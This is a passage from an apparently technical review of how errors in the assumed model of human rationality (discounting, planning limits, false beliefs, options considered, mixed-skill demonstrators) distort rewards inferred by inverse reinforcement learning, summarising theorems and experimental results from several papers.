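People also make mistakes because planning is hard. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan until it reaches a random limit on the number of states it can explore, then carries out the partial plan and searches again. Such an agent may use its only key on the wrong door and get stuck. To infer the agent's goal, the method runs many copies of this planner, each with a possible goal, and gives more weight to the copies whose plans match the agent's actions.

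Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this method with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes Boltzmann noise in each action. The standard version has to calculate the best action in very many states before it can interpret any behaviour. The researchers gave a second version the agents' full trajectories in advance, so that it could focus its calculations on the states that mattered. An observer wouldn't have the full trajectory while the agent is still acting, but providing it separates the quality of the behavioural model from the difficulty of the calculation. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of a trajectory.

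| Task | Possible goals | Limited-planner method | Bayesian method, standard | Bayesian method, trajectories in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The limited-planner method easily beat the standard version in the three larger tasks, largely because the standard version could not finish its calculations. In the task with doors and keys, the limited-planner method averaged 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 for the standard version. But by this stage the version with advance access ranked the true goal first more often than the limited-planner method in every task, even though its model of planning was less realistic.

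The realistic model did help in other ways. In every task except the taxi one, it gave the true goal a higher probability than the version with advance access did. It also handled backtracking better than the Boltzmann model. When an agent went back for a key it had forgotten, the Boltzmann model treated the return trip as a likely accident and kept favouring the wrong gem, while the limited-planner method switched to the right one.

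The imperfect trajectories in these tests came from the same kind of planner the method assumes, which gave the method an advantage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore tried other agents in two of the tasks. With doors and keys, accuracy was 73% for matching planners, 58% for Boltzmann-rational agents, 80% for optimal agents and 79% for five human players. With block words, the figures in the same order were 87%, 82%, 80% and 73%. Accuracy on block words fell to 43% when the agents used a much cruder estimate of how far they were from the goal. The method also only had to pick one goal from a short list, which is easier than recovering a full reward function.

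### What later work has repeated

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) reused three of the biases from Chan and colleagues: myopia, peak focus and optimism. They ran new gridworld tests with 1,000 candidate rewards and five demonstrations per run, and measured how much true reward the resulting policy lost. One observer assumed β = 1, another first fitted β to the agent's behaviour on four known rewards, and a third had the correct model of the bias.

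Fitting β reduced the loss for myopia and peak focus but made little difference for optimism. The best-fitting β stayed nearly the same across rewards for a myopic agent, so a value learned on one task worked on the next. It varied for an optimistic agent, and when the optimism was extreme, no candidate reward explained the behaviour well. The observer who fitted β often still did much worse than the one with the correct model.

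This repeats, with a different measure of success, the finding that ignoring a bias makes inference worse, though not fully independently, since Dragan co-wrote both papers. Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether a biased agent can reveal more than a rational one, so that claim still rests largely on Chan and colleagues' own simulations and proofs.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) uses simulated experts who share a reward but discount the future differently. In three small tasks, the inferred rewards were similar in structure to the true reward and worked in similar new tasks. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues consider agents that are still learning to act well. They prove that some methods can infer such an agent's reward, but that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

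Models of limited foresight can also predict people better without changing the inferred reward much. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fitted a model in which a person's planning depth varies with the situation, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. Its most likely action matched what people did 65% of the time in a road-crossing game and 72% in a driving game, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method. But the rewards from the two methods correlated at about 0.75 and 0.86, nearly as highly as rewards from repeated runs of the same method. The better predictions alone do not show that the new rewards are more accurate.

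The table compares the types of simulated agent. Its last column lists only results specific to one type. It omits Chan and colleagues' finding about observers who allow only for noise because that finding covers their biased agents as a group.

| Agent | Observer has the correct model | Observer allows only for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Better than with a rational agent at β = 10 | This is the correct model |
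| Misjudges its control | Better than with a rational agent at n = 0.1 | |
| Optimistic | Best of all types at ω = 3.16 | Fitting β makes little difference |
| Loss-averse | No setting better than a rational agent | |
| Focused on peaks | Some settings better than a rational agent | Fitting β helps |
| Myopic | Some settings better than a rational agent; log loss of 0.690 for the most short-sighted driver | Fitting β helps |
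| Tempted by immediate rewards | 59% probability that the agent prefers the café | Infers a preference for doughnuts |
| Wrong about the controls | Accurate rewards, after learning the beliefs from known tasks | Fails to recover the reward |
| Limited planner (mixed with optimal agents) | True goal ranked first in 67–91% of problems | 5–92%, or 80–100% with trajectories in advance |

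## Errors in the assumed model of the agent

In the bakery example, each extra trip made the observer more confident in the wrong answer. A method that fits a reward to behaviour selects the reward that makes its predictions best match what the agent does. If its model of the agent is wrong, this best-fitting reward is usually not the true one, and more data only help the method estimate that reward more precisely.

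### Growing surer of the wrong number

A person with a discount factor of 0.5 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 4 in two steps, because 0.5² × 4 = 1. Suppose a learner is given the value of the immediate reward and must infer the value of the later one from this indifference. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.9, it solves 0.9² × x = 1 and gets 1.23 instead of 4.

If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they choose each option half the time. The learner's 95% interval for the later reward typically runs from about 0.75 to 1.72 after 100 choices, and from 1.19 to 1.28 after 10,000. The learner could not detect the error from these data, because the wrong model predicts the even split exactly. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* mentions the sandwich variance, a correction to the usual measure of uncertainty, but the corrected interval would still be centred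 on 1.23.

The error can affect decisions. Suppose the learner has also correctly learned, from the person's choices between immediate rewards, that another treat is worth 2. An assistant relying on these estimates that could hand over either treat at once would pick the one worth 2 over the one worth 4.

### A limit on the damage

No formula matches people's behaviour exactly, so the practical question is how much a slightly wrong model distorts the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model can cause either a small or a large error in the reward. Their learner picks the reward weights θ̃ that make the recorded actions most probable under an assumed policy π̃, but the person follows π\*. They measure the model error by the KL divergence between the two policies, and the reward error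 by the squared parameter distance.

The paper's first theorem is a negative result for any environment with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any recording of behavior, there is a possible person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed one, in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward weights is more than half the largest possible.

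The construction depends on the exact actions in the recording. Suppose the learner sees someone turn the wheel 31.7 degrees to the right and infers that they want to go right. The person actually wants to go left, but when they do, they are more likely to choose an angle in a tiny range around 31.7 degrees to the right than in any other range of the same width. The range can be so narrow that this quirk hardly changes their policy, even though all the learner's evidence falls inside the range. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. Such a person would almost never choose an angle in so narrow a range, so a typical recording of them would not contain the misleading actions.

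Their second theorem is more encouraging:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

Here θ\* is the list of true weights, and the average on the right is over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of any action, plotted against the weights, to curve downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c.

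With unlimited data, the learner chooses the weights that give the assumed model its lowest log loss. At the true weights, this loss exceeds the lowest value any model could achieve by exactly the KL divergence, so the learned weights can reduce it by at most that amount. Because the loss curves upwards by at least c in every direction, true weights at a distance d from the learned weights have a loss at least cd²/2 higher. So cd²/2 can't exceed the KL divergence.

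In the discounting example, c is about 0.012 if the learner considers values between 0 and 4. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.55, which is nearly right, estimates the later reward at 3.31. Its error is 0.69, within the theorem's limit of 0.95. For a learner that assumes 0.9, the error is 2.77 and the limit is 9.3. That limit is uninformative because no error can exceed 4 in this range.

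Log-concavity fails if an action becomes less attractive and then more attractive again as a weight rises. Hong and colleagues give the example of a 3 × 3 grid in which going up is best when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. An agent that goes up could have a reward in either range, and a small error in the model can move the estimate from one to the other.

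Two corollaries limit the KL divergence for particular biases. The first limit is for a person with false beliefs about what actions do, and the second for a myopic person:

$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

|A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest size of any reward, and γ\* and γ̃ are the person's discount factor and the assumed one. Δ_P is the largest total difference, for any one action, between the transition probabilities that the person believes in and those that the learner assumes. Both limits shrink in proportion to the bias, but they are very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.8 and 0.9, the second limit is 40. A learner who assumed that people choose among the four actions completely at random would have a KL divergence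 of at most ln 4, or 1.39.

### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues also used simulations to measure how the error grows. In three gridworlds of 8 × 4 squares, an agent could risk falling into lava to reach a goal worth 3, or settle for a waypoint worth 1. It had a 30% chance of moving in a direction it did not intend. Some agents underestimated this chance, and others discounted the future too heavily. The learner knew the rest of the reward and searched 64 possible values for the goal, between 1 and 4. For both kinds of agent, the error in the inferred value grew with the KL divergence, but less than proportionally.

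The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, where the learner had to infer the horizontal position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots acted on a wrong estimate of the engines' power, and others were only partly trained.

The researchers tested a more realistic bias by having 10 people play a version of the game with simpler controls. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and used it as the demonstrator. They then gave the learner a series of behavioural models that mixed the imitation policy with a near-optimal one. The error in the inferred position shrank as the share of the imitation policy in the model increased.

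This is limited evidence about people, because the demonstrator was a single policy cloned from pooled play. The learner never had to deal with differences between players, or with habits that the imitation missed. Adding more of the demonstrator's own policy to the model was also bound to reduce the KL divergence, and at 100% the model matched the demonstrator exactly. Researchers who improve a model of real people more often correct one bias at a time. If two biases partly cancel, correcting only one could make the inferred reward less accurate.

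Each test also inferred only one number, and the theorem assumes the true reward is identifiable. This leaves out ambiguities, such as potential shaping, that affect most methods.

### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They measure error with a STARC distance, where 1 means two rewards rank policies in opposite orders and about 0.5 means they are unrelated.

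Let f be the assumed behavioural model and g the person's real one, each of which turns a reward into a policy. Skalse and Abate call f robust to g, with a tolerance of ε, if it meets four conditions:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε. Any reward that the learner infers is then close to the true one.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε. The learner would then also have succeeded if f had been correct.
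3. f can produce every policy that g can produce, so the learner never sees behaviour that its model rules out.
4. f and g are different.

The optimality model, which assumes that people always act optimally, fails the second condition when the tolerance is small, because two rewards can have the same best policies and still rank the other policies differently. The only exception is an environment with one state and two actions.

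The Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models meet the second condition. Skalse and Abate prove that these models are robust exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts for a slightly different reward. This would be true of someone who follows the Boltzmann formula but chooses as if they liked coffee slightly more than they do. It is hard to tell from this condition which real biases are harmless, so the paper also analyzes particular kinds of error.

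| Error in the model | Optimality | Boltzmann | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong β | Has no β | Harmless | Harmless |
| Any small change in the policy | Not robust at small tolerances | Not robust at any tolerance below 1 | Not robust at any tolerance below 1 |
| Slightly wrong discount factor | Not robust at any tolerance below 0.5 | Same | Same |
| Slightly wrong transitions | Not robust at any tolerance below 0.5 | Same | Same |

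*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, proves that a wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Small changes in the policy matter because preferences can be weak. With β = 1, someone who values tea 0.01 more than coffee picks tea 50.25% of the time, and someone who values coffee 0.01 more picks tea 49.75% of the time. A change of half a percentage point in how often someone picks tea therefore reverses the inferred preference. Considering only large rewards does not solve this, because potential shaping can make the rewards large without making the preferences stronger.

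An example shows why the discount factor matters. Two people with a discount factor of 0.89 can each go home directly or by way of a shop. Their rewards are the same, except that the second person gets 890 more for walking to the shop and 1,000 less for walking home from it. These changes cancel out, since 890 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 0, so the two people behave identically and a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 must infer the same reward for both. But at 0.9, the changes make the detour worth 10 less to the second person, which can reverse that person's ranking of the routes.

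With larger changes in opposite directions, two such people can have nearly opposite rewards at a discount factor of 0.9. Any single answer is then at least about 0.5 away from one of them. Bringing the two discount factors closer together doesn't help, because even larger changes have the same effect. Judging the rewards at 0.89 doesn't help either, because the learner then couldn't choose between rewards that look equivalent at 0.9 but differ at 0.89.

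A wrong model of the transitions causes a similar problem, as on the icy street, and can even reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which someone who tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. If leftward moves earn the negatives of these amounts, both rewards lead to the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid where nobody slips, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

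### How both results can hold

The two papers' error measures give opposite results for some mistakes. The observer who wrongly assumed β = 10, and so inferred a cost of 0.1 instead of 1 for the café walker, made a large error by squared parameter distance but none by STARC distance. If the learner confuses the tea drinker with the coffee drinker, the parameter distance is tiny but the STARC distance is at its maximum. Skalse and Abate criticise the use of parameter distance for this reason, and Hong and colleagues suggest that future work use better measures.

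The linear bound concerns one true reward and averages over datasets and the states the person visits, while Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward in the preference class. One contrived pair of rewards is therefore enough for a model to fail this requirement, though they acknowledge that such a model could still give good results for most rewards.

The most important difference is which rewards the learner may consider. Strong log-concavity requires the probability of the observed actions to fall in every direction away from the best estimate. Potential shaping changes the reward without changing that probability. If the class of rewards includes shaped versions of the same reward, there is a direction with no curvature, so c must be zero and the linear bound does not apply. The counterexample about discounting relies on potential shaping, and the one about transitions relies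 on dividing a reward among an action's chance outcomes.

In the example with the later reward, the class of reward functions has only one unknown number and does not allow shaping. Assuming a discount factor of 0.55 instead of 0.5 therefore changed the estimate only from 4 to 3.31. If the learner could assign any reward to any transition, the same mistake could lead it to infer the reverse of the person's preferences.

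The harm from a wrong behavioural model therefore depends on how tightly the data constrain the reward. If the reward has only a few weights and the data measure them all well, a better behavioural model should usually lead to a better reward. If the reward is a table with a value for every transition, or a neural network that can approximate one, even a nearly correct behavioural model guarantees little about the accuracy of the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the class of possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but they warn that the restricted class must still contain the true reward. Neither paper establishes how large these errors are for real people.

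### Options the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had, such as when it assumes a shopper saw cheaper peanuts that the shopper never noticed. Freedman and colleagues, who give this example, classify such mistakes by how the learner's assumed list of options compares with the person's real list, and by whether the best option across both lists was on the person's list.

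The simulated people each chose the best route from their own list of routes through 20 × 20 grids containing lava. Each class of mistake had 24 trials. *Regret* in the table is the true reward lost compared with a learner given the person's real options, so a negative figure means the mistake helped.

| Class | Learner's assumed options | Best option open to the person? | Learner's confidence | Mean regret |
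|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the real ones | Yes | Tends to be too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | All the real ones and others | Yes | Tends to be too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the real ones and others | Yes | Tends to be too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | All the real ones and others | No | Tends to be too low | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some of the real ones and others | No | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every class, so the mistakes often made no difference to what the learner would do. The high average in class B3 comes from a few trials with very high regret. One trial, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of the average, and the average is only about 1.6 standard errors above zero.

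These disasters can happen when the learner's list of options leaves out an option the person had. Suppose a person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the slightly better one. If the list omits the worse route but includes several shorter routes with less lava, the person seems to have made the worst possible choice, so the learner infers that they like lava and long walks. This cannot happen if the list includes everything the person could have done, because it then contains the worse route too.

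The figures for A1 and A2 are exact opposites because swapping the two lists turns one mistake into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and each pair of lists is equally likely in either order.

A natural misunderstanding can cause a harmful mistake. In a fifth grid, the simulated person took the word "goal" to mean the end of the route, so they considered only routes that finished there. The learner assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava altogether but didn't reach the goal. The regret was 0.67.

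Freedman and colleagues recommend assuming that the person chose from a long list of options. A long list is more likely to include every option the person had, with the best option among them. It is also less likely to omit some of the person's options while including a better one that they lacked. This seems sensible, but if the list adds good options that the person did not have, it becomes more likely that the best option on the list is one they could not have chosen, even when the list includes every option they had.

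### The reward is a hidden variable

These errors can go unnoticed because the methods learn by predicting actions, which researchers can observe, while the reward is hidden. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt gives the example of inferring what people think of different drinks from what they buy, without a record of the temperature. The model may then use something else in the data that varies with temperature as a substitute. It may also underestimate how strong people's preferences are and attribute day-to-day changes in what they buy to chance. In either case the model may predict purchases well, but this does not show that the variable it labels "utility" measures the customers' utility.

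Steinhardt and Evans applied this argument to inverse reinforcement learning in a 2017 post. They point out that a learner can misunderstand an agent's actions, information or long-term plans. For example, a pilot who hits back at an attacker may be making a choice that reflects the pilot's values, or may only be acting on reflex. Software that sorts video into actions has to assume something about which it is before inference begins.

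Long-term plans are a particular problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a few mistakes about how people plan might predict only 98%. An experimenter who picked the more accurate model would infer the wrong reward, and would predict that the person would keep doing the boring work even if a shortcut to the goal opened up.

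One objection is that people working towards a goal do the work differently from people who enjoy it, so predicting behaviour in more detail would favour the right model. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable, but they note that a similar idea failed in language modelling, where models that treated text as a simple sequence of words predicted it better than models that included grammar.

Collecting more of the usual data may not solve the problem either, because most records are short snapshots of many people and rarely show a plan from start to finish. Longer records also have gaps. For example, a log of someone's internet use might show them reading course notes every evening, but not the exam they passed or the internship they got as a result.

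### Checks for a wrong model

Experimenters usually can't compare the inferred reward with the true one, but they can look for signs that the behavioural model is wrong. The most direct check is to change the situation, and Steinhardt proposes judging a hidden variable, such as the reward, by how well it predicts behaviour in many different circumstances.

In the discounting example, the wrong model fits perfectly when the delay is two steps. If the experimenter shortens the delay to one step, the model predicts that the person will choose the later reward 53% of the time, but they choose it 73% of the time. With about 45 choices, the experimenter would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. The experimenter could also estimate the reward separately for each delay, which would give 1.23 for two steps, 2.22 for one step and 4 for no delay, although the person values the reward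 the same in each case.

Even a model that predicts behaviour correctly in every situation can have the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately, but he may be addicted and place no value on it. Predictions alone cannot establish whether he values smoking, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanations.

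A second check is to watch how the estimate changes as data arrive. Steinhardt and Evans simulated an agent, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it only on the last day. One model allowed for random noise but not procrastination. After six days, it gave a very high probability that she did not care about the task. When she finally did it, the estimate jumped back almost to its starting point, because the model now treated all her behavior as noise. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability that she did not care. A confident estimate that collapses after one observation suggests that something is missing from the model.

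Experimenters can also fit separate rewards to the early and late parts of a recording. If the two rewards clearly differ, either the person's preferences or their way of acting on them has changed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier work on people's mistakes assumes a policy that stays fixed over time, which is wrong for someone who is still learning.

Surprising choices are another sign that the assumed model may be wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot switch to a safe default policy if a person picks something that is not on the robot's list of options. A Boltzmann model gives every listed option some probability, so an experimenter using one should look for choices that are very improbable under every candidate reward.

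Researchers can also check the assumed model by generating artificial behaviour from the fitted model and comparing it with the recorded behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites evidence that human data differ noticeably from data generated with the standard models. The comparison should include patterns that the method did not fit directly, such as how long people wait before acting or how often they turn back.

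When an experimenter is unsure about part of the model, they can repeat the inference with other plausible values. For example, published estimates of how heavily people discount the future vary widely. In the example above, discount factors of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.9 give rewards of 4, 3.31 and 1.23. The experimenter needs to measure the person's discount factor only if an assistant would make different decisions with these three rewards.

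Behaviour on tasks whose rewards the experimenter already knows is the closest available substitute for ground truth. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using such tasks to train a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The experimenter can also hold some of these tasks back as a test, since a method that cannot recover the known rewards is unlikely to do better on unknown ones.

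## Learning the agent's biases together with its reward

The checks above can show that a behavioural model is wrong, but they don't supply a better one. An experimenter might therefore try to learn both the model and the reward from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules this out if the model can be anything, so every such method needs extra information.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests the idea on simulated agents. It assumes that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This assumption does not rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, so the paper tries adding a second one, either that the experimenter knows the person's reward on some tasks or that the person plans almost optimally.

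### A planner that can be trained

Both versions replace the fixed behavioural model with a *value iteration network*, a neural network that takes a map and a reward for each square and returns the probability of each action. Its layers carry out ten rounds of something like the Bellman update, but with adjustable weights, so training can make it plan overconfidently or short-sightedly. To reproduce the observed behaviour, the experimenter can adjust the weights alone, the rewards alone, or both at once.

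The first algorithm uses known rewards:

1. Train the planner on 7,000 policies from tasks with known rewards.
2. Freeze the planner, and adjust the rewards of 1,000 other tasks until its output matches the policies observed there.

The second algorithm starts from near-optimal planning:

1. Simulate 7,000 policies of an optimal agent, and train the planner to copy them.
2. Freeze the planner, and infer a first set of rewards from 8,000 observed policies.
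3. Adjust the planner and the rewards together from that starting point.

The tasks were random 14 × 14 gridworlds in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties and moves sometimes went sideways. Shah and colleagues simulated an optimal agent and five biased ones: a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic agent, and one overconfident and one underconfident agent, which misjudged the probability of a move's most likely outcome. They also simulated each agent with Boltzmann noise, for 12 demonstrators in total. The score is relative reward, the true reward collected as a share of the maximum. The table's first two columns average the study's figures for individual demonstrators.

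| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| First algorithm (some known rewards) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Second algorithm (near-optimal start) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Joint training without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, no learning of biases | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

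### Whether planning errors outweigh the benefit

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the bias helps, but that this benefit is "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. They measure this loss with optimal demonstrators, from whom the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, the first algorithm 86.9% and the second 86.2%. The last figure seems to be a slip, because the study's table gives 86.2% for a variant that adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn, and 88.5% for joint training, which the second algorithm uses. At 88.5%, the second algorithm's loss is 9.6 points instead of 11.9.

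Optimal demonstrators also have no bias to learn, so tests on them can measure only the performance lost by using the network. The claim holds across all six demonstrators without noise, where learning the bias gained almost nothing over assuming optimal choice, while exact planning gained about nine points. The result reverses with noisy demonstrators. When the agent was optimal apart from Boltzmann noise, the exact planner recovered only 8.7% of the reward, while both algorithms recovered about 91%. Over all 12 demonstrators, the two algorithms beat the exact planner by 18 and 15 points.

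The exact planner probably failed because of its assumption about noise, since its scores on noisy demonstrators are close to those of the network that assumed optimal choice. An exact planner with a Boltzmann model might have done much better, but the study did not include one. The figures therefore don't support the claim in general, or show that a learned planner beats an exact planner with a reasonable model.

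Much of the benefit also comes from learning how noisy the agent is rather than how it is biased. An experimenter who knew only whether each demonstrator was noisy, and picked the matching fixed assumption, would average 85.7%. The second algorithm barely improves on this. The first does better, mainly on the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where it recovered 98.5% and 98.8%, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% under the Boltzmann assumption.

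All these scores are fairly lenient. Shah and colleagues point out that a plan can score nearly the maximum by finding the best square and staying there, even if the inferred reward is wrong about the other squares. The algorithms also needed thousands of complete policies from agents whose bias never changed.

### Better predictions, worse rewards

Shah and colleagues also moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and measured how often each method predicted the demonstrator's actions. The table shows the results for optimal demonstrators.

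| Method | Actions predicted | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training without the near-optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Second algorithm | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Training in turn without the near-optimal start | 63.0% | −4.2% |
| First algorithm | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method with the best predictions recovered almost nothing, so an experimenter who chose by predictive accuracy would have rejected the method that recovered most. Joint training without the start also predicted best for each of the other 11 demonstrators, and the exact planner predicted worst.

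Without the near-optimal start, the numbers in the reward map need not work as rewards. For example, the planner might learn to head for squares with low numbers, which is the reversed explanation again. Moving the walls does not reveal this error, so the earlier check of predicting behaviour in changed circumstances is not enough when the method also learns the behavioural model.

Two of the figures are odd. Joint training without the start scored exactly 2.6%, with the same margin of error, for all 12 demonstrators, as if the inferred rewards did not depend on the demonstrator. The exact planner's predictions were also barely better than the 20% expected from guessing among five actions. Shah and colleagues note that several actions are often equally good, which lowers accuracy, but a planner choosing between two equally good moves should still match the agent half the time. The best predictor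 clearly failed, but the exact planner's low accuracy may partly reflect how the experimenters extracted its actions.

### Biases of a known form

Later methods mostly learn a few numbers that describe a bias instead of a whole planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* infers a reward shared by several experts and a separate discount factor for each. Cao and colleagues had shown that two experts can be enough to identify the reward if the observer knows both discount factors, but they may not be enough otherwise. In a small test problem, the researchers tried pairs of discount factors in steps of 0.01 and found, for every pair, a reward that perfectly explained both experts' behavior. About 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks.

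With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted, both in this problem and in two others. Each new expert adds one equation for every state-action pair, but only one unknown value per state and one discount factor, so the equations soon outnumber the unknowns. This analysis uses the experts' exact policies. With estimated policies, the method has to accept approximate matches, so it also accepts more wrong answers.

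Other work assumes that people save effort by ignoring information. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes models in which an agent must spend effort to learn about its situation and otherwise chooses optimally. Researchers can then infer both the reward and how much effort learning takes. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recovers the attention biases of simulated agents, but only when the experimenter supplies the reward. It leaves inferring the biases and the reward together to future work.

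### Demonstrators of unknown quality

Datasets often mix the work of skilled and unskilled people. If each person contributes equally and a standard maximum-entropy method treats them all as one expert, the resulting policy performs only as well as their average. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) proves this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The paper's method requires each demonstration to be labeled with the person who gave it. It assumes that person i acts on the weights θ + εᵢ, where θ is the shared true reward and εᵢ is a personal error. It also estimates a separate β for each person, so steadier people have more influence on θ.

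Separating θ from the errors is difficult. Suppose three walkers act as though the café were worth 3, 4 and 5. A shared value of 4 with errors of −1, 0 and 1 fits their behaviour, but so does a shared value of 2 with errors of 1, 2 and 3. Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large errors in the neural-network version of their method, which favours 4 in this example. If the true value were 2 and all three walkers overrated the café, the method would still favour 4. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that they can't guarantee recovery of the true reward.

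In gridworlds, their policies earned 30.3% more than those of the standard method, averaged over 121 combinations of noise and error. But the experimenters drew each simulated person's errors independently around zero, so the errors tended to cancel out, whereas biases that most people share, such as impatience, would not. The tests outside gridworlds measured only how well the policies performed, not how accurate the rewards were.

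Another approach limits how much an agent's mistakes can lose, without modelling the mistakes themselves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the observer sees one optimal expert and several weaker ones, and knows the most that each weaker expert could be losing. Suppose the best racing driver brakes late at a corner, and a weaker driver, known to lose at most two seconds there, brakes early. The observer can then infer that braking early loses at most two seconds, which they could not learn from the best driver alone. A weaker expert adds no information if they behave just like the best one, or if the limit on their loss is very loose.

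*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, from May 2026, removes the need for an optimal expert. It keeps every reward r that satisfies

$$\max_{d}\; r\cdot d \;-\; r\cdot d_k \;\le\; \epsilon_k \qquad \text{for every demonstrator } k$$

Here d_k lists the share of discounted time that demonstrator k spends on each state-action pair, and the maximum is over all policies. The experimenter must supply ε_k, an upper limit on how much reward demonstrator k loses. If these limits are correct, adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of remaining rewards and never removes the true one.

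The paper gives two guarantees about how far the truly optimal policy can fall short under any remaining reward. If some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally, the shortfall is at most the distance from that mixture to the optimal behaviour plus the mixture's average ε. The second guarantee applies even if no mixture is near-optimal, provided that any reward under which the optimal policy looks bad would also make some demonstrator exceed its limit.

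That condition can easily fail. Suppose three walkers each know the better route at only one of three equally important junctions. Each gets two junctions wrong and loses two thirds of the available reward, so the limits must be at least that high. Under the reversed reward, each walker gets only one junction wrong and loses one third. The reversed reward is therefore within the limits, even though the data include the better route at every junction.

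In the main experiment, simulated agents crossed a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, and the experimenters recorded 100 trajectories from each agent. When each agent knew how to use only one portal, the new method reduced the optimal policy's shortfall under the inferred reward from 0.389 with one agent to 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method, the shortfall hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. When the agents knew progressively more portals, the shortfall fell to 0.002 with the new method and 0.330 with the maximum-entropy method. The maximum-entropy method used the same β for every agent, so the experiment does not show how the new method compares with one that estimates each person's β, as Beliaev and Pedarsani's does.

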